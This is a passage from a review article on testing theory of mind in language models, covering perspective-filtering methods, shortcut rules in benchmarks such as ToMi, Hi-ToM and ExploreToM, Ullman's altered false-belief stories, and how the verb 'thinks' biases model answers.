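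The controlled test by Liao and colleagues, which varied location and access separately, is better evidence. Their system initially got all four variations right in only 12% of scenarios, even though it never lost track of the object. Giving it a separate record for each character raised that share to 96%. The most important bookkeeping is therefore the record of who had access to what.

Whether this counts as bookkeeping or perspective-taking depends partly on terminology. *To Think or Not To Think* sorts models' mistakes into several types. If a model says Owen believes an object is in its latest location, even though he left before the last move, the paper calls this a "state tracking error". It treats answering from the wrong person's point of view as a separate type. But false-belief questions are designed to detect the mistake about Owen, so classifying it as poor bookkeeping would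 mean classifying failure on a classic false-belief test the same way.

Yi and colleagues reasonably reply that a test isn't very demanding if a short list of fixed rules can settle who knows what, because a model only has to recover the rules and apply them. They contrast such tests with stories in which the consequences of an event depend on broader knowledge. For example, whether someone hides may depend on how much they mind being found, and a person's reaction to an event may depend on the norms of their profession. Yi and colleagues suggest giving the same verb different consequences in different stories, so that no single set of rules would work.

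This is a good argument that the benchmarks test a narrow kind of theory of mind, but it doesn't show that models fail them for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. A four-year-old who passes the false-belief task might also be applying the simple rule that people don't know about things they haven't seen, and psychologists count understanding that rule as part of the ability.

Correct records also seem not to be enough, since many of the models that Jung and colleagues tested did badly on false-belief questions even when given correct labels of who perceived what. Across their eight models, skill at producing such labels had no clear correlation with accuracy on ordinary belief questions, but skill at inferring beliefs from correct labels did correlate with it, most strongly on FANToM. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and the second correlation is partly an artifact of taking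 both scores from the same questions. Still, the models that kept the best records were not clearly better at belief questions, as they should have been if record-keeping were the main obstacle.

Some questions require interpreting the record of what characters said and heard. In an example from Liao and colleagues, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. She was trying to help if she believed the magazine was in the cabinet, but was probably misleading him if she believed it was on the table. The record is the same in both cases.

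Liao and colleagues matched answer options directly against the records for 300 MuMA-ToM questions about what one person believes the other's goal is, and got 76% accuracy. Their full system, which also weighs how well each possible mental state explains people's behaviour, reached 96.7%. So the records were enough for about three quarters of these questions, but most of the rest required the ability to infer goals.

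### The errors that remain

Yi and colleagues inspected 40 questions that PDDL-MIND got wrong. In 13 cases, the model had parsed the story incorrectly. In the other 27, the trace was correct, but the model made a mistake about someone's beliefs or goals, or about what they would have done in other circumstances.

In one of the 27, Karen opens a fridge and then a microwave that contains a bag of chips, and closes both without taking anything. The question is whether she has been looking for chips or a remote control. The trace correctly listed the chips among the things she had seen. The model's output included the possibility that she might be looking for something else, since she had left the chips in the microwave, but it answered "chips" on the grounds that nothing she did had any connection with a remote control.

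A strict program can make a small parsing error worse. David walks to a kitchen cabinet, opens and closes it, and is about to open another. The model wrote that he moved from the kitchen to the cabinet, as if the cabinet were another room. The trace stopped there, presumably because the next action required him to be in the kitchen. The model then had to infer his goal from a trace in which he hadn't seen inside any cabinet. The model had made the same kind of mistake with Karen, moving her from the kitchen to the fridge, but that time the program dropped the move and continued.

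The 27 failures are consistent with the idea that models lose points on these benchmarks mostly through bad bookkeeping, because they are a share of the few errors left after the bookkeeping has improved. With the full method, GPT-4o still got 11.7% of MMToM-QA, 11.2% of MuMA-ToM and 20% of FANToM wrong. If about two thirds of the errors on each benchmark were inference errors, faulty inference lowered the model's scores by roughly 8 to 14 points, while the full method added 27 to 47 points over chain of thought.

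However, those 27 to 47 points do not measure bookkeeping alone. Given an explicit list of what Kailey heard, the model only has to search for one remark instead of inferring what she knows. A model that fails without the list and succeeds with it may have been bad at tracking what she heard, bad at using that information, or both.

Yi and colleagues recommend running new benchmarks in the same three ways: without rules, with rules but no checks, and with the full method. Questions that models still get wrong with a correct trace would be better candidates for testing reasoning about minds. This seems sensible, provided the trace contains only facts about the world. If it also contains who saw what, the procedure will discard questions that test whether a model can work out who saw what.

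### S3AP: a parse that includes observations

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, also separated parsing from reasoning, but found that most of the remaining errors came from parsing. In their format, S3AP (Structured Social Simulation Analysis Protocol), a language model divides the story into time steps and records the state of the world and what each character observes and does. It can also add the characters' thoughts, beliefs and emotions. No program checks the parse, and the model that answers the question receives it along with the original story.

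For the last step of the Mia story, the parse might give the state as "The key is in the drawer, Noah is in the kitchen, and Mia is away", Noah's action as "moves the key to the jar", and Mia's observation as "none". The model that writes the parse isn't given the question, so it can't tailor the parse to the question. But it does receive one worked example and rules for each benchmark, and the rules for ToMi are much like PercepToM's.

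The table shows accuracy with chain of thought alone and with an added parse by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The FANToM scores are low because they again use strict scoring.

| Model answering | Reworded ToMi | Hi-ToM | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8% → 90.5% | 66% → 75% | 39.6% → 49.1% | 65.2% → 69.2% |
| o1 | 83.5% → 93.2% | 87% → 88% | 41.5% → 62.3% | 72.5% → 78.5% |
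| o3 | 95.5% → 96.5% | 93% → 91% | 54.7% → 64.2% | 71.5% → 73.5% |

Across seven models and five benchmarks, the parse helped in 30 of 35 cases. GPT-4o's gains are hard to interpret because o3, which was already much better at most of these tasks, did the parsing and may have passed on its own understanding of the story. But o3 also improved by nearly 10 points on FANToM with its own parses, so parsing had some benefit even without a stronger model.

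A better test of this worry used parses by the smaller o3-mini, which scored 81.7% on reworded ToMi when it answered questions directly. These parses raised o1's accuracy from 83.5% to 94.3%, slightly more than o1's own parses did. Since o3-mini was no better than o1 at answering the questions, the gain can't come only from o3-mini passing on better answers. This supports the idea that writing down who observed what and drawing conclusions from it are partly separate skills.

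The model that answers must still be able to use the parse. On 100 reworded ToMi questions, o3's parses added 13 to 14 points for Qwen3 models with 32 and 80 billion parameters, but only 1 to 2 points for two much smaller models. The small models scored close to 50% with or without the parse, even though it gave a mostly correct account of what everyone observed.

Zhou and colleagues put the same content into JSON and into a plain bulleted list. GPT-4o scored 85% with chain of thought alone, 88% with JSON and 89% with bullets, again on 100 questions. The gain seems to come from the content, and the format seems to matter little.

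On MMToM-QA, S3AP added 4 points for GPT-4o, whereas PDDL-MIND's parsed events added 16 before the program checked them. The two experiments used different questions and prompts, but the gap suggests that a small, fixed set of actions can help more than a stronger parser that writes free-form descriptions. Such a set is much easier to write for household searches than for ordinary social life.

Zhou and colleagues then examined 64 reworded ToMi questions that o1 got wrong when it wrote the parse and answered from it. They attributed 51 of the errors to parsing and 5 to reasoning, and left the other 8 unclassified. In PDDL-MIND's failures, by contrast, reasoning errors were twice as common as parsing errors. The benchmarks differ, since reworded ToMi has harder sentences and no questions about goals. The two groups also define parsing differently. In S3AP, the parse includes what every character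 observed, so listing Mia as a witness to a move she missed is a parsing error. In PDDL-MIND, the model never writes such a list, because the program works out what each character has seen and heard.

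## Does filtering make the question answerable by a simple rule?

In the Mia story, a correct filter leaves the drawer as the key's only location. A model could then answer correctly without any notion of belief, for example by following the rule "name the last container mentioned", which ignores Mia, Noah and what either of them saw.

| Text | Mia leaves before the move (correct answer: drawer) | Mia stays and watches (correct answer: jar) |
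|---|---|---|
| Full story | jar (wrong) | jar (right) |
| Correctly filtered story | drawer (right) | jar (right) |

The rule fails only on the full false-belief story, so a right answer on a correctly filtered story is no evidence that the model understands false beliefs. This applies to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 96% score with the oracle filter.

Filtering turns "Where does Mia think the key is?" into "Where is the key?" in a shorter story, and the proper way to answer the second question is to name the key's last location in that story.

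Models may not use the rule, even though it would work. When Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4o correctly filtered ToMi stories, it answered only 66% of the true-belief questions correctly, whereas the rule should have scored close to 100%. Some of the shortfall may come from ToMi's answer key. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that works out the answers to ToMi's second-order questions from a log of who did what. Its answers matched the key on all 550 questions that ToMi marks as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68% of the other 1,448.

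The argument also doesn't cover every question or prompt. SimToM's filter removes nothing for "Where does Noah think Mia thinks the key is?", so the rule gives the wrong answer, "jar". The rule also gives the wrong answer if the second prompt still contains the original story, as in the adapted SimToM from *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. That prompt includes an instruction to use only the model's filtered notes, but it also includes the move to the jar.

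### Is the filter itself a shortcut?

Producing the filtered story still requires working out who witnessed what, because a correct filter removes the move if Mia missed it and keeps it if she watched. The last-container argument therefore applies only to the answering step.

HopTrace, another system by You and colleagues, divides the work this way. A language model turns the story into a list of records, each with a location for the object and a note of who had access to that information and who knew about whose access. To find where Noah thinks Mia thinks the key is, a program looks up the latest record that Noah had access to and believed Mia also had access to. This is the last-container rule applied only to the records that meet those conditions. On 90 test questions, it was right 73.1% of the time with records written by language models and 100% of the time with correct records. Correct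 records gave a perfect score because You and colleagues used the same lookup rules to define the right answers. All the errors therefore came from the step in which a model recorded who knew what.

However, a model could produce a correct filter by following a simple rule, such as deleting everything after "Mia leaves". Small changes to the story would expose this.

| Story | Correct answer | Answer after deleting everything that follows "Mia leaves" |
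|---|---|---|
| Noah moves the key, then Mia leaves | jar | jar |
| Mia leaves and comes back, then Noah moves the key in front of her | jar | drawer |
| Mia leaves, and Noah moves the key and phones to tell her | jar | drawer |
| Mia stays but is asleep when Noah moves the key | drawer | jar |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's mistake about Emma, who left only after the move, was even cruder than this habit would produce.

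SimToM's rules about rooms make the habit harder to detect. A model that follows them would get the second story right, but probably not the fourth, because Mia is asleep in the room. Filtering prompts help by letting an experimenter see which sentences the model dropped from the story. If it dropped the move whenever Mia had left, even when Noah phoned her, it was responding to the word "leaves" rather than to what she knew.

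### How many benchmark questions yield to simple rules?

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) searched eight benchmarks for shortcuts. They gave a language model a small sample of questions with answers and asked it to propose rules. They then turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the right answer.

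Four benchmarks failed this audit: ToMi, Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, which uses a program to generate stories that models find difficult. On ExploreToM, two rules together answered 87% of the questions.

| Rule | Share of questions covered | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name the only room in the story, or the one it emphasizes | 58% | 98% |
| Name the last container mentioned | 42% | 72% |

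Adding a third rule, which names the first container mentioned, raised the total to 91%. None of these rules uses information about who saw what. Even on the full stories, naming the last container was right for 72% of the container questions, so a filter could correct at most the other 28%.

The simple rules found for ToMi answer its control questions, so they don't show whether its belief questions have shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues found that if a question contains "really" or "now", the final container is always the right answer, and if it contains "beginning", the first container is right 98% of the time. But "Where is the key really?" is a reality question, and naming the final container is the correct way to answer it, without considering anyone's beliefs. The "beginning" rule likewise answers memory questions, which, like reality questions, are controls and should be easy.

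Zhong and colleagues also write that the two rules alone reach 75% accuracy on ToMi as a whole. This is hard to understand, because reality and memory questions make up only about a third of the benchmark. The rest of the 75% must come from answering the belief questions in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

Their rule for Hi-ToM does concern beliefs. It gives the object's location when the first person named in the question leaves. Zhong and colleagues report that it scored 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. The rule is close to the correct method for a first-order question, but for "Where does A4 think A3 thinks A2 thinks A1 thinks O is?" it ignores A3, A2 and A1.

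The 99% can't hold for the whole published dataset, though. Hi-ToM contains every question twice, with two different prompts. You et al. found that the official answers to the two copies differ for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, so a rule that gives one answer per question could score at most 77% on the fourth-order copies. Zhong et al. may have used only one copy of each question or a different version of the data.

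You and colleagues' own audit explains why skipping people so often works. They count how many different events are needed to settle the beliefs in a question. One example is "Where does Noah think Mia thinks the key is?" If Mia stays and watches the key being moved from the drawer to the jar, that one event settles both what Noah believes and what he believes Mia believes, so a model can ignore Mia and still be right. If she leaves before the move, the question needs two events, because the move settles Noah's own belief but his belief about hers depends on the earlier event that put the key in the drawer.

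By this measure, most questions are easier than their order suggests. Among the highest-order questions in each benchmark, 36.2% in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM needed a separate event for every person in the chain. On 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the right answer was the same as the object's real location or the answer to a question about fewer of the people.

People benefit from such overlaps too. In HopToM, a new benchmark by You et al., some questions need a separate event for every person, while the controls have an easier route. In a small pilot, participants who couldn't reread the stories answered 41.7% of the fourth-order controls correctly, but only 6.7% of the questions without an easier route.

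### Telltale words in the answer options

Zhong and colleagues found that the other four benchmarks, OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, passed their audit. They attribute this to the benchmarks' questions about intentions and similar states, which require more than tracking events.

*ToMATO* also did well in a comparison of individual words. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) built it by having language models converse in pairs and write down their private thoughts before speaking. The questions ask what a character was thinking at a given point. The wrong options are the same character's thoughts from other points in the conversation, so they resemble the right one in style and subject.

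Shinoda and colleagues then checked whether particular words appeared in correct answers significantly more or less often than chance would predict. The share of such words was 1.16% in ToMATO, 3.34% in Social IQa (a set of questions about everyday social situations), 4.49% in FANToM and 6.04% in ToMBench, which covers a range of psychological tests.

These differences are weaker evidence than they seem. At the threshold Shinoda and colleagues used, about 5% of common words would look biased by chance alone, and rare words are less likely to reach that threshold. The shares therefore depend partly on how many rare words a benchmark contains. The ranking is still consistent with Zhong and colleagues' audit, in which FANToM's shortcuts were mostly in its wording. For example, in its two-choice questions about facts, an option containing "does not provide" was always wrong.

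A second check on ToMATO used a program that picks the option sharing the most words with the question. It scored 36.8%, compared with 25% for guessing, 77.9% for the best model and 87.3% for people. So word matching helps a little but can't explain the best models' scores. Neither check would detect the last-container rule, which depends on the order of events, not on which words appear in the options.

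### Ullman's altered stories

The worry that models pass false-belief tests by following familiar patterns goes back to Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Ullman started from a story that Kosinski had used, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box and also leaves, and John comes back. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 98% probability to John thinking the cat was in the basket.

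Ullman then replaced the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent plastic one, so John can see the cat in the box when he returns. GPT-3.5 still gave 94% to the chest and 0% to the box. It made the same error when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room.

Filtering doesn't help when a character misses a move but later sees where the object ended up. Suppose the jar is made of glass, and Mia comes back to the kitchen and looks around. A filter should delete the move, because she didn't see it happen. But no sentence in the original story says that she sees the key in the jar, so the drawer is the only location left for the key and the last-container rule gives the wrong answer. A filter that can only delete sentences can't add what Mia has just learned. The model would have to write a new sentence or infer from the glass jar that she can see the key, and it can't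 make that inference if the filtered story no longer says where the key is.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues built a larger test from Ullman's alterations. The table shows Ullman's results for GPT-3.5 and theirs for GPT-4.

| Story | GPT-3.5: probability of the original location | GPT-4: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (the original location is correct) | 98% | 97.5% |
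| The containers are transparent | 94% | 0% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 97% | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 99% | 68.8% |

The correct answer to every altered story is the object's real location. An older model, text-davinci-002, did much better than GPT-4 on three of the alterations, scoring 66.7% on transparent containers, 71.4% on objects placed on the containers and 93.8% on questions about the person who moved the object. It may only have named the latest location more often, since following the last-container rule gives the right answer to every altered story. A result is convincing only if the model passes both the altered and the unaltered versions.

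Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If someone suspects that a machine has memorized its times tables, a hundred correct answers to questions like 5 × 5 don't make up for failing at 213 × 261. This is a persuasive argument against a general ability, but it doesn't identify which part of the ability is missing.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tried to find what GPT-4 was missing. In their stories, a transparent container holds ice cream but is labelled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. They changed the text a little at a time and measured how often GPT-4 gave the right answer, ice cream.

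| Change to the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container and recognizes what it says | 27% |
| Anna looks at the container and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| Anna looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognize its contents. The sentence about recognizing what the label says is a good control because it is the same length and almost identical. However, saying that Anna recognizes what is inside nearly states what she believes. The result shows that GPT-4 could use this knowledge once it was given, as the oracle filter also showed for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

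de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, so that models couldn't have seen them in training, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. The models solved most of them. But with objects placed on the containers, every model scored zero, and with transparent containers only GPT-5 got even partial credit. In one story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude wrote that this was "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

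de Haan and colleagues suggest that these two alterations are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. Claude's explanation fits a simpler account just as well, that it recognized a familiar type of story and gave the usual answer. There were only two questions for each alteration, and the models date from 2025, so this is not strong evidence about what current ones can do.

Shapira and colleagues also warn that a prompt can help a model too much by revealing the structure of the task. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintentional hints. The warning applies to the rules about rooms in SimToM's prompt, which accounted for nearly all of SimToM's lead over chain-of-thought prompting with GPT-3.5-Turbo on ToMi's false-belief questions.

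### Controls that would separate the explanations

Filtered stories are shorter, which might itself raise accuracy. A control would delete the same number of sentences at random. In the four-sentence Mia story, this would remove the move only a quarter of the time, so a model that names the last container would usually answer "jar". If accuracy rose nearly as much as with a real filter, the shorter length would explain the gain. Random deletion could also remove "Mia leaves", which would change the correct answer, so the experimenter should use longer stories and delete only sentences that don't matter.

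The generic reasoning step that Wilf and colleagues tested controls for the extra model call, but not for the deletion of text. SymbolicToM partly tests the effect of deletion because it also drops sentences that don't involve anything named in the question. Sclar and colleagues found that this extra cut raised average accuracy by 3.5 to 15 points for four models, including GPT-3, and lowered it by 4 to 5 points for GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL. Shortening a story without regard to who knows what can therefore help weaker models a lot. But SymbolicToM had already filtered these stories by perspective, so we can't tell from this result what shortening alone would do.

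Another control adds a distractor, a second container in the part of the story that Mia knows. If she puts an apple in a bowl just before she leaves, the filtered story mentions the bowl last, but she still thinks the key is in the drawer. A model that names the last container mentioned would answer "bowl". The control wouldn't detect a model that names the key's last location, but that is the right way to answer once the filter has removed the move.

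Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, ran a similar control on stories without a filter. In one story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint it. They randomized whether the painter Carol saw went first or last. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on the order, so it was relying partly on which colour came last. The three models with 7 billion parameters did well in either order. They had to ignore a colour that was still in the text, although the story stated explicitly what Carol had and hadn't seen.

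Steele and colleagues also tested a model with 3 billion parameters on second-order beliefs. When the text included both the believed colour and the real colour, the model scored 28%, well below the 50% expected from choosing between them at random. When the text included only one colour, it scored 94%. This is the clearest evidence for the last-container argument, because a model that couldn't track the belief at all got nearly every question right once the competing answer was removed. Filtering a false-belief story also removes the competing answer.

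A control against one rule may miss others. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), the most common error was naming the first place where the characters had been together, and o3-mini made this error far more often than GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1. A simple precaution would be to run several such rules on the filtered stories and publish their scores next to the model's.

The most direct test of the filter uses stories in which being in the room doesn't determine whether a character knows about the change. HopToM has many such stories, with characters who watch in secret, fail to pay attention, misread what they see, or leave and return. You et al. compared chain of thought with TimeToM, which lists the events each character is aware of and removes the rest. The table shows the average accuracy across GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

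| Method | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order | Fifth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| TimeToM | 72.5% | 67.5% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| HopTrace | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

TimeToM lowered every model's accuracy on first-order questions by 15 to 21 points, even though its filter should work best on these questions and it had helped GPT-4 a great deal on ToMi. One likely reason is that TimeToM's original prompt ties a character's awareness of an event to being in the same room, which usually holds in ToMi but often fails in HopToM. But You and colleagues had to adapt the prompts, and TimeToM made about 34 model calls per story, each of which could introduce an error. Telling these causes apart would require reading the lists of events to see whether the models wrongly removed events that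 characters had learned about from outside the room.

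## Do words such as "thinks" change the answer by themselves?

The sentences "Mia thinks the key is in the ..." and "Mia goes to get the key from the ..." should both end with "drawer" if Mia missed the key's move from the drawer to the jar, and with "jar" if she saw it. In recent experiments, many language models leaned towards the old location after "thinks", even when the character had watched the object move. Filtering and tracking prompts use many words like "thinks" and "knows", so some of their gains could come from the wording.

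### Twelve scenarios in sixteen versions

The evidence for this effect comes mainly from one set of passages. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote 12 scenarios in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. In one of them, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Each scenario has 16 versions, which combine four choices:

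- Sean watches Anna move the book, or he is out of the room.
- The last sentence is "Sean thinks the book is in the ..." or "Sean goes to get the book from the ...".
- The story mentions the box first, or the basket.
- The story mentions the box last, or the basket.

This makes 192 passages. The model reads each one up to the missing word, and the researchers check which word it gives the higher probability, "box" or "basket".

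A model that always names the first or last place mentioned would score 50%. Sean also leaves the room in both kinds of story, either before the move or after it, so a model can't pass by assuming that anyone who leaves doesn't know about the move.

Applied to Mia, the design separates belief tracking from a reaction to the verb:

| Story | Last sentence | Correct answer | Answer if only the verb matters |
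|---|---|---|---|
| Mia misses the move | Mia thinks the key is in the ... | drawer | drawer |
| Mia misses the move | Mia goes to get the key from the ... | drawer | jar |
| Mia sees the move | Mia thinks the key is in the ... | jar | drawer |
| Mia sees the move | Mia goes to get the key from the ... | jar | jar |

A model that responds only to the verb gets half of these items right. But it would score 100% on a benchmark that used only "thinks" and reported only false-belief accuracy.

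The original experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which got 74.5% of the passages right. Its answers depended partly on whether the character had seen the move, but it also leaned towards the old location after "thinks" and towards the real one after "goes to get". People scored 82.7% after the researchers excluded 513 of 1,156 participants for failing a check on where the object was at the start or end of the story. Without those exclusions, people who named one of the two locations were right 73.1% of the time.

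### How large is the effect?

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The word "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief passages and lowered it on true-belief passages. The estimated interaction between the verb and the type of belief was 2.07 in log-odds, with a 95% credible interval of 1.70 to 2.46.

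Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, so 2.07 corresponds to a factor of about eight. For example, "thinks" might multiply the odds by 3 when the character missed the move and by 3/8 when the character saw it.

The effect is easiest to see in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched that data and did not find the passages in it. These are the models' scores at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text:

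| Model size (parameters) | False belief: "goes to get" | False belief: "thinks" | True belief: "goes to get" | True belief: "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% |
| 13 billion | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% |

After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model named the old location in 93.8% of false-belief stories and 81% of true-belief stories, where the character had watched the move, a difference of only about 13 percentage points. After "goes to get", it named the old location in 54% of false-belief stories and 10% of true-belief ones, a difference of 44 points. The model therefore tracked what the character saw more closely after "goes to get", even though its false-belief score was lower with that wording.

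The 7-billion model, by contrast, named the real location almost every time after "goes to get", and it took what the character saw into account only after "thinks". "Mia goes to get the key from the jar" rather suggests that the key is in the jar, so "goes to get" isn't a neutral baseline, and this may explain some of the gap between the two endings. An experiment with only two endings can't show how much each contributes. Each score in the table also rests on just 48 passages.

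Among the 17 models, the larger ones did better on false-belief passages and worse on true-belief ones. Adults also found the true-belief passages slightly harder, but the gap was much smaller. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model deserves credit for theory of mind only if it does well on both.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, weakened the effect by improving false-belief accuracy after "goes to get". Training for reasoning strengthened it by lowering false-belief accuracy after "goes to get", and also lowered true-belief accuracy. Only two of the model families had reasoning versions, and the estimates are imprecise. The researchers also read the probabilities directly from the unfinished sentence, so the reasoning models answered without the long chain of thought they normally write.

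Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found a similar bias in 41 open-weight models. On average, the models were more likely to name the old location after "thinks", although the effect varied widely in size and a few models showed the reverse. The effect was stronger in larger models, whereas Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no reliable change with model size. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Both groups used the same 12 scenarios, so this is a useful replication across models but not across stories.

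### Why would "thinks" suggest a false belief?

One explanation comes from linguistics. If Noah knows that the key is in the jar and that Mia knows it too, he would normally say "Mia knows the key is in the jar". If he says "Mia thinks the key is in the jar", he seems unsure or seems to believe that she is wrong. "Knows" presupposes that what follows is true, so choosing "thinks" weakly implies that the speaker can't presuppose it. Linguists call this implication an anti-presupposition.

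A model could learn to associate "thinks" with false beliefs from text in which the word often introduces doubtful or mistaken claims. It would then favour a location other than the object's real one, which is the right answer in a false-belief story but the wrong answer in a true-belief story.

People show a similar bias. When Trott and colleagues reanalysed the 613 human responses from the original experiment, the odds of naming the old location were about 2.8 times higher after "thinks" than after "goes to get". This put people almost exactly in the middle of the 41 models. But whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers far more than it affected any model's. The researchers conclude that patterns in language could be enough to explain people's reaction to "thinks", but not their sensitivity to what the character saw.

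The human result makes some of the models' true-belief errors more understandable, because a reader who is told that Sean "thinks" the book is somewhere might reasonably suspect that he is wrong. But the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model mostly answered according to the verb, even when the events of the story pointed to a different answer, whereas people mostly still relied on those events.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that familiarity also affects the answer. The exact passages were not in OLMo 2's training data, but they closely resemble the classic false-belief story, in which the character is always wrong. A familiar plot and the word "thinks" may together trigger the usual answer. They suggest testing this by training models on text without such stories.

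### When does the effect arise in training?

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, ran the passages on copies of models saved at different points in training. They compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family trained on less than a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size and the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed around chance overall. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of pretraining.

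In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reaction to "thinks" also appeared late. Its accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" dropped suddenly, just as its accuracy on false-belief passages with "goes to get" rose. Both changes would be expected if the model had started naming the old location more often. A plot of only the false-belief scores might have looked like the sudden emergence of theory of mind.

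Later training didn't remove the effect. It improved the model's false-belief accuracy after "goes to get", but accuracy after "thinks" hardly changed.

Rivière and colleagues also changed the last sentence so that it was about the character who had moved the object. In one story, Marta moves some wine from the garage to the fridge, so she must know it is in the fridge. Yet after sentences such as "Marta thinks the wine is in the ...", the 13-billion-parameter model tended to favour the old location, even though it could usually report where the object had ended up and who had moved it there. This is some of the clearest evidence that "thinks" can lead a model to an answer that contradicts the story. The word isn't the only cause of the error, because the model favoured the old location more when the other character had missed the move. It seems to have partly confused the two characters'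 beliefs.

### The "think" direction

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then looked for the effect inside a model. They used the instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion OLMo 2 model because the two endings produced such different answers in it. The method has four steps:

1. Take pairs of passages that are identical except for the last sentence, which has "thinks" in one and "goes to get" in the other.
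2. Record the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer, at the last word of each passage. Subtract the "goes to get" activations from the "thinks" ones. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space.
3. For each scenario, calculate the direction from the other 11, so that it can't carry details of the story under test.
4. Add the direction to the model's activations while it reads the test passage, or subtract it, and see which location the model now favours.

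This intervention, called steering, worked best in layers 10 to 12:

| Passage | Accuracy after adding the direction | Accuracy after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | rose | fell |
| False belief, "thinks" | fell | fell |
| True belief, "goes to get" | fell | rose |
| True belief, "thinks" | little change | rose |

Most of these results are consistent with a direction that pushes the model towards the old location. The exception is that adding the direction to false-belief passages with "thinks" lowered accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that a second push was redundant and disrupted the model. The most informative result is in the last row, where subtracting the direction reduced the model's mistakes about characters who had seen the move, even though the text still said "thinks".

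Calling this a "think" direction may be too specific, because the endings differ in more than one word. One ending describes a belief and the other an action, and the direction contains every difference between them.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found a direction with similar effects without varying the verb. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice either sees him do this or has already left. The question is always where she would go to find the truck. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations on the two versions and used the difference to move the model's answer from one street to the other.

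Sahin and colleagues obtained similar directions from tasks that had nothing to do with minds. In one, a photograph taken before the truck moved still shows it on Elm Avenue. In another, a copied list in a computer program keeps its old values after the original changes. The direction from the photographs shifted answers about Alice slightly more than the one from the belief stories, and the one from the program was about three quarters as effective. They conclude that the model uses a general signal for whether a record differs from the current state of the world.

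"Thinks" might activate this kind of signal whether or not the story requires it, which would explain why one word can have a similar effect to a character missing the move. But the two groups studied different models, so it is unclear whether they found the same thing.

Other experiments show that "thinks" doesn't always override the story. In Steele and colleagues' stories about painted cups, the models always completed a sentence of the form "Carol thinks the cup is ...". Changing which painter Carol had seen changed the answer in about 99% of cases, for three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A model that relied on "thinks" alone could not have done this. These stories are much less like the classic false-belief story, which fits the idea that the plot and the verb jointly influence the answer.

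Steele and colleagues also isolated a part of one model's activations that makes the model answer from a character's belief instead of reality. They found this part using sentences with "believes", but it also worked in sentences with "reckons" and "is convinced". The effect therefore doesn't depend on a single word, and any bias from "thinks" may extend to similar verbs.

### What does this mean for prompts?

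These experiments varied the sentence the model had to complete, not a filtering or tracking prompt. The claim that similar words in a prompt could by themselves raise false-belief accuracy is therefore an inference.

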